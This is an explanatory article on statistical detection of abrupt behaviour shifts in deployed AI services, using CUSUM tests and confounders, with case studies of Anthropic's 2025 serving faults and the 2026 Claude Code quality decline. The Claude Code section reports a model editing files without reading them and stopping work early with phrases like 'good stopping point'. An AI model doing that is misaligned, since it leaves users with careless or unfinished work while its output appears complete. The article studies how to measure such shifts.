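# Detecting abrupt behaviour shifts in deployed AI systems despite confounding events

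## What a change-point test does and what can mislead it

An AI service such as a chatbot consists of a trained model, instructions that the operator places before every conversation, software that fetches documents, safety filters, and the servers that run them. The operator can change any of these overnight, and so can a fault. Users then get different answers to the same questions. Detecting an abrupt behaviour shift means using measurements of the service in use to establish that such a change has happened, and when. Operators need this to catch faults early, and customers and outside researchers need it because they rarely see the operator's record of changes.

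Most of the statistical methods for detecting abrupt shifts are older than the AI systems they are now used to monitor. Engineers developed them for production lines, and hospitals and disease-surveillance agencies later adopted them. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats a deployed language model as another process to monitor. The operator scores each interaction, and an alarm sounds when a running statistic of the scores passes a limit. The statistic is easy to compute, but the alarm is harder to interpret because the score depends on the users and on how it is measured, as well as on the system.

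### Behaviour shifts and their confounders

A behaviour shift is a lasting change in how the system responds to the same request in the same context. Suppose an operator edits the hidden instructions on a Tuesday night, and from Wednesday the chatbot declines to give the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen, a question it used to answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so some day-to-day difference in answers is expected even without a shift, and someone has to decide how large a difference counts. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) proposes computing a measure of the behaviour for successive versions of the model and counting a difference as a shift if it exceeds a threshold chosen for that measure and application. Its example threshold is ten percentage points. That would be too coarse for a service that refuses 2% of requests, so setting the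 threshold requires a judgement about what size of change matters, which no statistical constant can replace.

A confounder is anything other than a behaviour shift that moves the monitored measurement at about the same time. One example is a mix shift, a change in the proportions of different kinds of request. If a nursing school gives its students access to the chatbot, more of the questions will concern drug doses, and refusals will rise even though the chatbot treats each question as it did before. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measured such changes in WildChat, a collection of real requests to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. On a similarity score where values near 0 mean very different sets of text, requests from different periods averaged 0.54 and requests from different regions averaged 0.05.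 When a service opens in a new country, its mix may therefore change more in a week than it did in the previous several months.

Some changes in the mix are seasonal, meaning they recur by hour, weekday, school term or year. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, found many such patterns in 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot between January and September 2025. Programming outranked games on weekdays but fell behind at weekends, and topics related to schoolwork declined in summer. Programming was also much more common in January than in September, which they attribute partly to less technical users joining. Nine months of data isn't enough to distinguish a yearly cycle from a one-off change in who uses the product, and operators of young AI services have the same problem with their own data.

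A known shock is an event with a known date, such as a release, an outage or a news story, that the analyst expects to move the measurement. An election, for example, brings a chatbot many more political questions for a few days. Whether a recurring event counts as a known shock or as seasonality depends on how much history the analyst has. Costa-Gomes and colleagues saw relationship questions surge on Valentine's Day, which an analyst with data from only one February would treat as a known shock and an analyst with five would treat as seasonal. A transient incident is a disturbance after which the measurement returns to its earlier level. An overloaded server might cut replies short for two hours, and the software that counts refusals might count the shortened replies as refusals.

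Many operators use a second language model, the "judge", to grade a deployed model's replies, and the judge's provider may update it without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as judge and found that scores on the same material moved by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, a shift that would look like a change in the product on a dashboard.

### The cumulative sum test

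A change-point test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether, and when, the process behind a series of measurements changed. It needs a baseline, meaning an earlier period, or a model fitted to that period, against which to judge new measurements. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is among the simplest and still in wide use. Each day the analyst computes

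S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. Here z_t is the day's measurement minus the baseline, divided by the standard deviation of a normal day. The allowance k comes off every day, so that ordinary ups and downs cancel and the sum keeps falling back to zero. A lasting rise larger than k adds a little each day until the sum passes h. The usual choice for k is half the size of the rise that the analyst wants to catch quickly.

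For example, a service might sample 10,000 replies a day and normally refuse 2.0% of requests. Chance alone gives the daily rate a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points. Suppose the test uses k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the operator changes the instructions and the true rate rises to 2.2%. That is a rise of 1.43 standard deviations, so S grows by about 1.43 − 0.5 = 0.93 a day. Starting from zero, it passes the limit of 5 on the sixth day, when it reaches 5.57.

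Real daily values scatter around this path, so people describe the test by averages. The detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm. The average run length is the average time before a false alarm. *XCHART Statement* (SAS Institute, 1999) tabulates both for many settings. Its values for k = 0.5 and h = 5 translate into the refusal example as follows.

| Lasting rise (standard deviations) | True refusal rate | Average days to alarm |
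|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 931 (false alarm) |
| 0.25 | 2.035% | 142 |
| 0.5 | 2.07% | 38 |
| 1 | 2.14% | 10.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.21% | 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.28% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.42% | 2.6 |

The test thus takes about six days to detect the rise to 2.2% and gives a false alarm about once every 930 days. A higher limit, h, makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. With h = 6, the average run length rises to 2,553 days, and the delay in detecting a rise of 1.5 standard deviations increases from 5.8 to 6.8 days. With h = 4, the run length falls to 335 days and the delay to 4.8. Watching for falls as well as rises requires a second sum and halves the run length from about 930 to 465 days.

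Adding up excesses speeds up detection only when the excesses are small. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the two-sided CUSUM with the simpler rule of raising an alarm when a single measurement lies more than three standard deviations from normal. To detect a change of one standard deviation, the simpler rule needs 44 measurements on average and the CUSUM needs 10. For a change of three standard deviations, the simpler rule is slightly faster, averaging 2.0 measurements against the CUSUM's 2.6.

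All these figures assume that the baseline is exactly right, which it never is. The table gives a delay of 142 days for detecting a real rise of a quarter of a standard deviation. If the analyst sets the baseline too low by the same amount, the test will raise a false alarm in the same time. Errors of this size are common, because a baseline averaged from 16 normal days has a standard error of a quarter of a daily standard deviation.

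The standard deviation of 0.14 points is also too low, since it covers only the random variation from sampling replies. Suppose that a fifth of requests are sensitive and refused at 6%, the rest are refused at 1%, and the sensitive share varies from day to day with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The real standard deviation of the refusal rate is then 0.17 points, and false alarms come about every 200 days instead of every 930. Correlation between neighbouring days causes more false alarms. In *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, Song (2026) simulated series with no change, in which each value carried over half of the previous one. A test that treated the values as interchangeable, with a nominal error rate of 5%, reported a change in 488 of 1,000 series.

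The estimated date of a change can also be wrong, even when the test correctly detects the change. Analysts commonly date the change to the day the CUSUM last left zero. In the textbook chapter's worked example, the true average rises after the seventh observation. The CUSUM detects this quickly, passing its limit at the twelfth, but it had last left zero at the second. An engineer matching that date against a release log would have blamed the wrong release. Song reports a more extreme case with a different kind of test, which detected 499 of 500 simulated changes but typically placed the change at observation 34 when it came after observation 60.

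### A false alarm from a change in traffic

So far the test has had only chance to contend with. The overall refusal rate is a sum over the types of request:

overall rate = Σ (share of type i) × (propensity on type i)

The propensity is the probability that the system behaves in a given way, here by refusing, on a given kind of request. In the example above, 80% of requests have a propensity of 1% and 20% have a propensity of 6%, so the overall rate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 6% = 2.0%. If the shares become 75% and 25%, the overall rate rises to 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 6% = 2.25%.

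That is a rise of 1.79 standard deviations, and the alarm sounds after four or five days, sooner than it did for the edited instructions. Yet a user who repeats an old question has the same chance of a refusal as before. The alarm is correct because the process behind the overall rate did change, but it would be wrong to conclude that the system's behaviour changed. Better tuning will not help, because any setting slow enough to miss this mix shift will also miss a behaviour shift of the same size. More data would only lead to the false conclusion sooner.

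Short disturbances can also trigger an alarm. If a fault raises the refusal rate to 3% for one day, z is 7.1 and the sum passes the limit of 5 that evening, even though the rate is back to normal by morning. A weekly cycle has a milder effect, because on weekdays the allowance k removes much of what the sum gained at the weekend. But the sum is still closer to the limit each Sunday, so a chance alarm is more likely then than on other days.

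### Repeated checks and parallel charts

A test with an average run length of 931 days can still raise a false alarm much sooner. If a test has the same small chance of a false alarm each day, the waiting time follows a geometric distribution, with many short waits and a few very long ones, and Song points out that a false alarm is then certain to happen eventually. A CUSUM behaves roughly this way, so its chance of at least one false alarm in the first year is about a third.

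The CUSUM's limit allows for daily use, but false alarms are a worse problem when people repeatedly run a test designed to be run once. A conventional test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive if the analyst runs it once, on a date picked beforehand. Song took thresholds that were correct for one fixed date in a series of 120 observations and applied them to the most suspicious date found by a search. The false positive rate rose from about 5% to between 30% and 51%, depending on the method and the number of variables. Recalculating the threshold for the whole search brought it back to about 5%. Li evaluated a 5% test on a rolling window, repeated with each new observation, which he describes as the industry's usual practice for monitoring a judge model. It raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came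 before the change.

Crude corrections for repeated testing can make a detector far less sensitive than its operator intended, and the operator won't know by how much. Consecutive rolling windows share almost all their data, so their results are strongly correlated. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) showed that simple upper bounds on the false-alarm rate can then be orders of magnitude too high. One alternative is an anytime-valid test, which keeps the false-alarm rate within its stated limit however often anyone checks the data.

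Parallel measurements multiply false alarms, as repeated ones do. An operator who runs the CUSUM above on 100 separate series, say 20 topics in five languages, should expect a false alarm about every nine days if the series are independent. But separate charts can detect a change confined to one topic much sooner. Suppose one topic makes up 2% of requests and its refusals double from 5% to 10%. The overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, and the overall chart takes nearly three weeks to detect it. A chart for that topic alone, with just 200 replies a day, takes two or three days. In an experiment by Li where a mild decline affected a single topic, separate tests by topic detected it, but a pooled test never did at any of the sampling rates he tried.

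Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms in this kind of routine monitoring. He simulated 30 days of operation by drawing a random batch each day from the Adult Income dataset, which has about 30,000 census records with 14 features such as age and occupation. Since every batch came from the same source, every alarm was false. He compared five detectors at batch sizes from 50 to 500 and repeated each run with five random seeds.

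The population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring, did worst. It sorts a feature into bins and compares the proportions in the new batch with those in the reference data. With 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 100 records it did so on 29 days, with 150 on an average of 12.2, with 200 on an average of 1.6, and with 300 or more on none. This is largely because the index is higher for small batches even when nothing has changed. With ten bins, it averages roughly 9 divided by the batch size, which is 0.18 for a batch of 50. Singh used the standard alarm threshold of 0.2 for every batch size, so with 14 features and a batch of 50, at least one feature was almost bound to exceed it.

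The other four detectors mostly stayed below one false alarm in 30 days. Three are statistical tests. Kolmogorov–Smirnov compares the distribution of one feature at a time, while maximum mean discrepancy and least-squares density difference compare all features jointly. The fourth detector trains a classifier to tell new records from old, and it gave three false alarms at the smallest batch size. A low false-alarm rate is of little use, however, if the detector also misses real shifts. When Singh gradually shifted the age feature by up to 20 years, maximum mean discrepancy never detected the change, while Kolmogorov–Smirnov flagged the largest shift on 90% of the affected days.

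The study supports the warning about small batches and a fixed threshold, but little else. It used one tabular dataset and no text. A test at the 5% level, run daily, should fire by chance on an average of 1.5 days in 30, but the three statistical tests fired on 0.6 or fewer, which suggests that they were not operating at their nominal level. Singh also writes that a stricter threshold, the Bonferroni correction for testing many features, cut false alarms substantially, but his full results list identical counts with and without it. The simulated days were also easier than real ones because they included no weekends, news or new customers.

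### Why the overall rate is not enough

All five of Singh's detectors monitor a model's inputs. On a chatbot, they would react to the nursing students and miss the edited instructions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' writing, found that most monitoring relies on indirect evidence of this sort, because the correct answers needed to check a model's outputs arrive late or never. But a model can keep performing well after its inputs change, or start making mistakes while they stay the same.

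Watching the output rate instead creates an identification problem, because no amount of data on the overall rate can distinguish a mix shift from a behaviour shift. The rate of 2.25% arose when the sensitive share grew from 20% to 25%, but it would also have arisen if the shares had stayed the same and the propensity on sensitive requests had risen from 6% to 7.25%. In both cases each sampled reply has a 2.25% chance of being a refusal, so the daily counts follow the same distribution. Even with only two types of request, the overall rate gives one equation with three unknowns, which are the sensitive share and the propensity for each type.

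By the same algebra, behaviour can change without moving the overall refusal rate. If the propensity to refuse falls from 1% to 0.5% on ordinary requests and rises from 6% to 8% on sensitive ones, the overall rate stays at 2.0%, even though people with sensitive questions are refused a third more often. Song proves more generally that if a summary of the data has the same distribution before and after a change, no test that uses only that summary can detect the change more often than it raises false alarms.

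Every method therefore needs further information, and each kind comes with an assumption. The most obvious kind is a covariate, a recorded feature of a request or period, such as topic, language, customer type or hour, that helps predict the measurement. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a system that classifies skin lesions in a clinic where patients' ages vary through the day. The clinic wants to detect a faulty camera without raising alarms about age, so the test should respond only to differences that the ages cannot explain. For a chatbot, topic labels let an analyst compare propensities within each topic, or split a rise in the overall rate into a part due to the mix of topics and a part due to behaviour. This assumes that the labels are fine enough. If the "medical questions" category comes to contain more questions about overdoses, for example, that change in the mix could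 still be mistaken for a change in behaviour.

An analyst can also avoid relying on user traffic by sending a fixed probe, an identical request repeated over time, but this only shows how the system responds to the requests used as probes. Another option is a concurrent control, a comparison group measured at the same time as the suspect group and exposed to the same outside events, such as users still on the old version. This works if measurements from the two groups would have moved in parallel without the suspected change.

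To check whether the judge model has changed, Li uses a fixed set of replies that people have already graded. The current judge regrades a few of them at regular intervals. The replies and the human grades never change, so only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its grades and the human ones. In Li's experiments, this method correctly identified a new judge version in all 60 runs and a stricter grading instruction in 110 of 120. If the gap stays the same, the judge probably hasn't changed and something in the service has. The new users and the edited instructions remain possible explanations, because neither affects the stored replies.

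## Three overlapping faults in Claude, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began reporting worse answers than usual. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the reports to three faults in the software and servers that run the models. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

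The routing fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 were misrouted to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Short requests got worse answers there. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of requests across servers, raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too.

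The output corruption began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answers, and some got code with obvious syntax errors.

The token-selection fault came from a long-standing bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, then picks at random from the likelier ones. Anthropic rewrote the code that does the picking and removed an old workaround that had been hiding the bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the likeliest tokens then sometimes returned completely wrong ones. This depended on how many requests the chip was processing together, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so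 the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

| Fault | Began | Models | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August, worse from 29 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix on 4 September, reaching Anthropic's own platform and Google Cloud fully by 16 September and Amazon Bedrock by 18 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
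| Token selection | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Anthropic took some time to establish how many faults there were. *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on Anthropic's status page, lists two in its 9 September entry and marks both as resolved. The postmortem of 17 September describes three.

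### Why the faults were hard to see

Ordinary server monitoring counts failed requests and measures response times. A misrouted request still got an answer, so it did not count as a failure. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, call such failures silent and describe one they ran into. When two processes updated the same conversation at once, one erased the other's turn, yet every request returned a success code. They noticed only because the model kept to its assigned persona less well when traffic was heavy.

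Anthropic tested the quality of Claude's answers, but its evaluations were noisy and missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For instance, a coding assistant that makes a syntax error can read the error message, correct the line and still pass a benchmark task, even if it takes longer than it should. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults, unless users had submitted them as feedback.

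Users' reports contradicted each other. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, while the rest noticed nothing. Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. The corrupted output appeared on neither platform.

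People had other reasons to complain. Weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers took effect on 28 August, the day before negative reports spiked, and many developers had already reacted angrily to their announcement, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, on separate capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. A count of complaints would have combined the effects of all these problems. Willison also remarked, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, that complaints of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded.

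### Dilution and sample size

Even with perfect scoring, the fault would have been hard to detect because it affected so few requests. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, but if the right servers completed 80% of tasks and the wrong ones 70%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall success rate by only 0.008 × 10 = 0.08 percentage points. Averaging an effect with unaffected cases weakens it, which is called dilution.

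To detect a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, an analyst needs to score roughly this many requests in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal and an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real (80% power).

| Comparison | Success rates | Scored requests needed in each group |
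|---|---|---|
| Before and after, 0.8% misrouted | 80% and 79.92% | 3.9 million |
| Before and after, 16% misrouted | 80% and 78.4% | 10,000 |
| Right servers and wrong servers | 80% and 70% | 290 |

The formula squares the difference, so a share 20 times larger cuts the requirement about 400-fold. If misrouting lowered the success rate by five points instead of ten, all three numbers would roughly quadruple.

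A CUSUM on the overall rate would have done no better. With 10,000 scored requests a day, a fall of 0.08 points is 0.2 standard deviations, which a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would take about 200 days on average to detect. Anthropic deployed its fix after 30 days. If 16% of requests had been affected every day, the alarm would have come in about two days, but 16% was the share in a single hour.

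The direct comparison takes little work only if the operator records which server handled each request. A random sample would need about 36,000 requests to include 290 misrouted ones. With server records, the analyst can score only the misrouted requests and a similar number from the correct servers.

### Comparing serving paths

Stratification means dividing the data into groups and analysing each group separately. Here the useful groups are serving paths, the combinations of platform, hardware and server pool that handle requests. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from Google's guide to running online services, gives an example in which a new version fails on 20% of its requests but receives 5% of traffic. The overall error rate is only 1%, which may look like ordinary noise, but the errors are obvious when each version is plotted separately.

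OpenAI used this approach when users of Codex, its coding agent, complained that autumn that it had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team linked user feedback to the exact hardware that had produced each answer and ran evaluations on every type of hardware. The team found no single large fault, but some older machines performed slightly worse, and it removed them.

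Monitoring each of Claude's serving paths separately would have missed the effect of the load-balancing change on 29 August. The change altered each pool's share of the traffic, but answers to short requests were presumably no worse within either pool than the day before, so a CUSUM on each pool would not have raised an alarm. Users still saw a behaviour shift, because the same question was now more likely to get a poor answer. To detect such a shift, the analyst has to compare the pools with each other and also track how traffic divides between them.

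Even that comparison can mislead, because the servers for long inputs also handle long requests. If those requests are harder, these servers will score lower even without a fault. A fair comparison uses only short requests from both sets of servers. It should also match requests by hour if the load balancer diverts more traffic at busy times, when a different mix of users may be online.

### Canary releases and other concurrent controls

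A canary release puts a new version on a small part of the service for a limited time while the rest, the control, keeps the old one. Engineers then compare the two. Google's chapter warns against comparing the whole service before and after a release, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in the measurements.

The old version serves as a concurrent control, so the effects of events that influence both groups equally cancel out. In August 2025, this would have removed the effects of daily and weekly cycles, news about Claude, and a change in the judge model, as well as most of the effect of the new usage limits. The effect of the limits would cancel fully only if both groups had the same proportion of heavy users.

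Anthropic deployed changes to small canary groups first, but dilution also weakens canary comparisons. If 0.8% of the canary's own requests go to the wrong servers and none of the control's do, engineers still need 3.9 million scored requests from each group. Comparing the groups also can't reveal faults in anything they share, such as a load balancer, because both get worse together. Google therefore recommends checking absolute targets too. It also recommends running one canary at a time so that the effects of different changes do not mix. Anthropic's deployments of 25 and 26 August caused faults that overlapped for days.

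The comparison also depends on how users end up in each group. When an operator assigns them at random, the groups differ only by chance. In many staged releases, the first users to get the new version are the most active ones or those who install updates promptly. *Experimentation*, a chapter on measuring such releases, recommends also measuring both groups before the release and allowing for the difference that already existed. Suppose early updaters had a success rate of 84% before the release and 81% after it, while everyone else went from 80% to 79%. The new version looks two points better if we compare only the rates after the release, but early updaters lost three points while the others lost one, so the release probably did harm. This method is called difference-in-differences, and it too assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the release.

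Counting the users in each group can reveal that assignment has gone wrong. If 5% of 100,000 users should be in the canary but it has 5,300 users instead of 5,000, a chi-squared test gives 18.9, and a value that high would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 tests. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, describe this check at LinkedIn, where about 10% of experiments that counted only affected users had once been biased. In one, an improved recommendation algorithm changed the sample by bringing people back to the site more often. Bad answers from a chatbot could have a similar effect by making some users retry and others leave. A matching count doesn't prove that the groups are alike, though, because a canary of 5,000 unusually active users would also pass the test.

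### Users as clusters

The sample sizes so far treat every request as an independent observation, which sticky routing makes unrealistic. A user with a difficult project may fail many times in a row on any server, and sticky routing puts all those failures in the same pool. The usual correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to test prompts written from shared templates, is the design effect:

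design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of requests per user and ρ is the correlation between requests from the same user. Dividing the number of requests by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten requests per user and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 290 requests from 29 users carry about as much information as 104 independent ones. Comparing the server pools would then require about 810 requests from each pool.

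Ignoring the clusters also produces false alarms. With these values, a test that should find a difference between two identical pools 5% of the time would find one about 24% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluations, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the data. It describes them as a sliding scale, from counting a user as one observation when all their results are identical to counting every request in full when the results are unrelated. With few users, even the estimate of the correlation is unreliable. In simulations, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, obtained accurate formula-based confidence intervals only after adjusting the degrees of freedom as well as the sample size. In this example, the adjustment would reflect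 the 29 users rather than the 290 requests.

Sending each request to a random server would largely remove the problem, because each user's requests would fall into both pools, but it can also hide faults. In *A Sticky Situation*, a 2021 talk about canaries at Netflix, Tucker explains that a failed request in a non-sticky canary usually succeeds on the next try because the retry reaches a healthy server. Netflix therefore built canaries that keep each user in one group for the whole test. These reached a clear result in about 45 minutes instead of at least two hours, partly because they also read customer data every second instead of every minute. Stickiness helped there because Netflix knew which group each user was in. Retries can still inflate the counts. In one Netflix test, each lost playback showed up as about four errors.

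### Searching the deployment log

Once a test has dated a change, engineers can look up what they altered shortly before. This is a good place to start because, in Google's experience, new software and configuration trigger most incidents. For the spike in complaints on 29 August, a complete change log would have narrowed the search to that day's load-balancing change and the deployments of 25 and 26 August.

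Anthropic knew that complaints were rising but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes, and it did not at first suspect the load balancer. The load balancer change was routine and did not alter the model or the code that generates text. It exposed more traffic to a fault that was already 24 days old, so a search for code newly broken on 29 August could easily have found nothing.

Anthropic also gave another explanation that same day, announcing that a rollout of new serving software had degraded Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and that it had already reversed the rollout for that model. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces the notice. The dates match the output corruption, which continued in Sonnet 4 until 2 September. If the same rollout caused the corruption in both models, engineers could have used the log entry that explained the Opus fault to find the Sonnet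 one several days sooner.

When the log lists many changes that could have caused a fault, engineers can bisect them by testing the version halfway through the list, discarding the half that cannot contain the fault, and repeating. Five tests are enough for 32 changes if there is only one fault and every test gives the right answer. Neither condition held here, because three faults overlapped and the evaluations were noisy. If each test is right 90% of the time, all five are right only 59% of the time.

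*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 70 resolved silent errors in two widely used open-source programs for serving language models. In about half of the cases, developers had compared the faulty program with a trusted one. Ekka automates this comparison by running the same prompts through both programs. It then applies change-point analysis across the sequence of calculations inside the model, rather than across days, to find the earliest step from which the results stay wrong. It identified the cause on the first attempt in 80% of test cases. The method requires an error that engineers can reproduce. Anthropic could not reproduce the token-selection fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

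A log also has to cover more than code. sysdesign-wiki's *Treat data as code deployment* quotes Netflix on an incident that occurred although nobody had deployed code or changed a configuration. An engineer's manual repair during an earlier incident had corrupted a data feed, and the company's code canaries did not detect the problem.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens and added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous evaluation on the servers customers use, and tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. Claude Code's quality nevertheless declined again between February and April 2026.

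Some outsiders wanted other remedies. Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that Anthropic was relying on more evaluations when the compiler bug called for ordinary automated tests of the code. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a developer's blog post written before the postmortem, demanded the change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times so that customers could check whether the usage limits had played a part. The postmortem supplied many of the dates and percentages, but not the full logs.

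Continuous evaluation on live servers would detect the routing fault only if the test requests reached every server pool. Of 1,000 test requests sent through normal routing in mid-August, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Sending the same fixed test requests directly to each pool would keep those few results from being lost among the rest.

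## The decline of Claude Code, February to April 2026

Claude Code is a program that passes messages between a developer and one of Anthropic's models. It adds instructions, keeps the record of the session, and reads files, edits them and runs commands based on the model's output. The 2025 faults were in the servers and the software that runs the models. The spring 2026 faults were in Claude Code and its settings, so they did not affect developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

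Users began complaining of worse results in early March. Anthropic initially could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problem. The most detailed public evidence came from a customer.

### One team's logs

On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page. Its title was "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates", according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Her collaborator Ben Vanik built the analysis behind the issue and had Claude write it up. He posted the full version, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), under the username benvanik. It covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760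 tool calls (single actions such as reading or editing a file) and 17,871 blocks of reasoning (text that a model writes before it answers or acts).

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | not given |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
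| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

Reads per edit is a proxy for how carefully a model works, since a model that edits code without reading the surrounding code is more likely to break something. It was 21.8 in the three days to 1 February, then 6.3, 5.2, 2.8 and 3.2 in the next four weeks, and between 1.6 and 2.5 in every week after that.

Claude Code stopped saving the text of its reasoning in early March, so Vanik estimated the length from the signature, a string of coded data that each block of reasoning still carried. In 7,146 blocks that had both the text and a signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. The estimated median length of the reasoning was 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 on 1–5 March and 600 from 12 March.

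Vanik also wrote a "stop hook", a script that searches the model's last message for more than 30 phrases such as "good stopping point" and makes the model keep working if it finds one. The script fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March and, by his account, never before. This is the weakest of the measures. Vanik added each phrase after an incident, and he doesn't explain whether the script was running before 8 March or whether he searched the older transcripts for the same phrases. If the script wasn't running and he didn't search them, the earlier zero isn't evidence that the phrases were absent. The published counts are also inconsistent, since the categories add up to 149 and the daily figures to 176.

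The baseline also rests on little data. Claude had deleted most of the January logs, and the percentages in the table imply about 1,160 edits in the first fortnight, against 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. The team also went from running one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February to running between five and ten or more across ten projects in early March. Its monthly requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341, although people typed about as many prompts as before. This large change in the mix of work could have affected every measure in the table, but it cannot explain the first fall in reads per edit, which came in the week of 16 February, before the team scaled up.

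Interruptions depend on the user's patience as well as on the model. Someone supervising ten sessions may press the stop key sooner than someone supervising two. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another theory about the complaints, that users get used to a tool that once impressed them and start noticing its flaws. This habituation could increase interruptions, but it would not by itself make the model read fewer files.

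### Changes in logging mistaken for changes in behaviour

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered on GitHub and copied the answer to Hacker News as bcherny. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the display and did not affect how much the model reasoned. Saved transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, so when Claude analysed them, it might have mistaken the missing text for a lack of reasoning.

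An analyst who plotted the average length of the saved reasoning would have seen it fall to zero by 12 March even if behaviour had not changed. Using the signatures to estimate length avoids most of this problem, and the estimated fall of 67% came before 5 March, when the first blocks were hidden. Reads per edit doesn't depend on the reasoning text. Cherny's objection still counts against Vanik's claim that the hiding of reasoning "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality. It also leaves some doubt about the estimates from March onwards, because Vanik could check the link between signature and reasoning only while the reasoning was visible.

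Vanik also suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. Before the display change, the longest hourly median signature was 2.6 times as long as the shortest. Afterward, it was 8.8 times as long. But two of the later hours contained only 13 and 50 blocks, and without them the later ratio is also 2.6.

Later releases of Claude Code show how easily an ordinary update can disturb such measures. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix on 16 April for a fault that made the model re-read files it had just edited. The fix should lower reads per edit, even though it is an improvement. The same documentation notes that another release replaced the separate search tools on Mac and Linux with search programs that the model runs through its general command tool. Anyone who counts only calls to the old search tools would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped searching.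 Analysts can avoid this error by recording both formats side by side for a week or two, or by recomputing the whole series from the raw logs under one definition.

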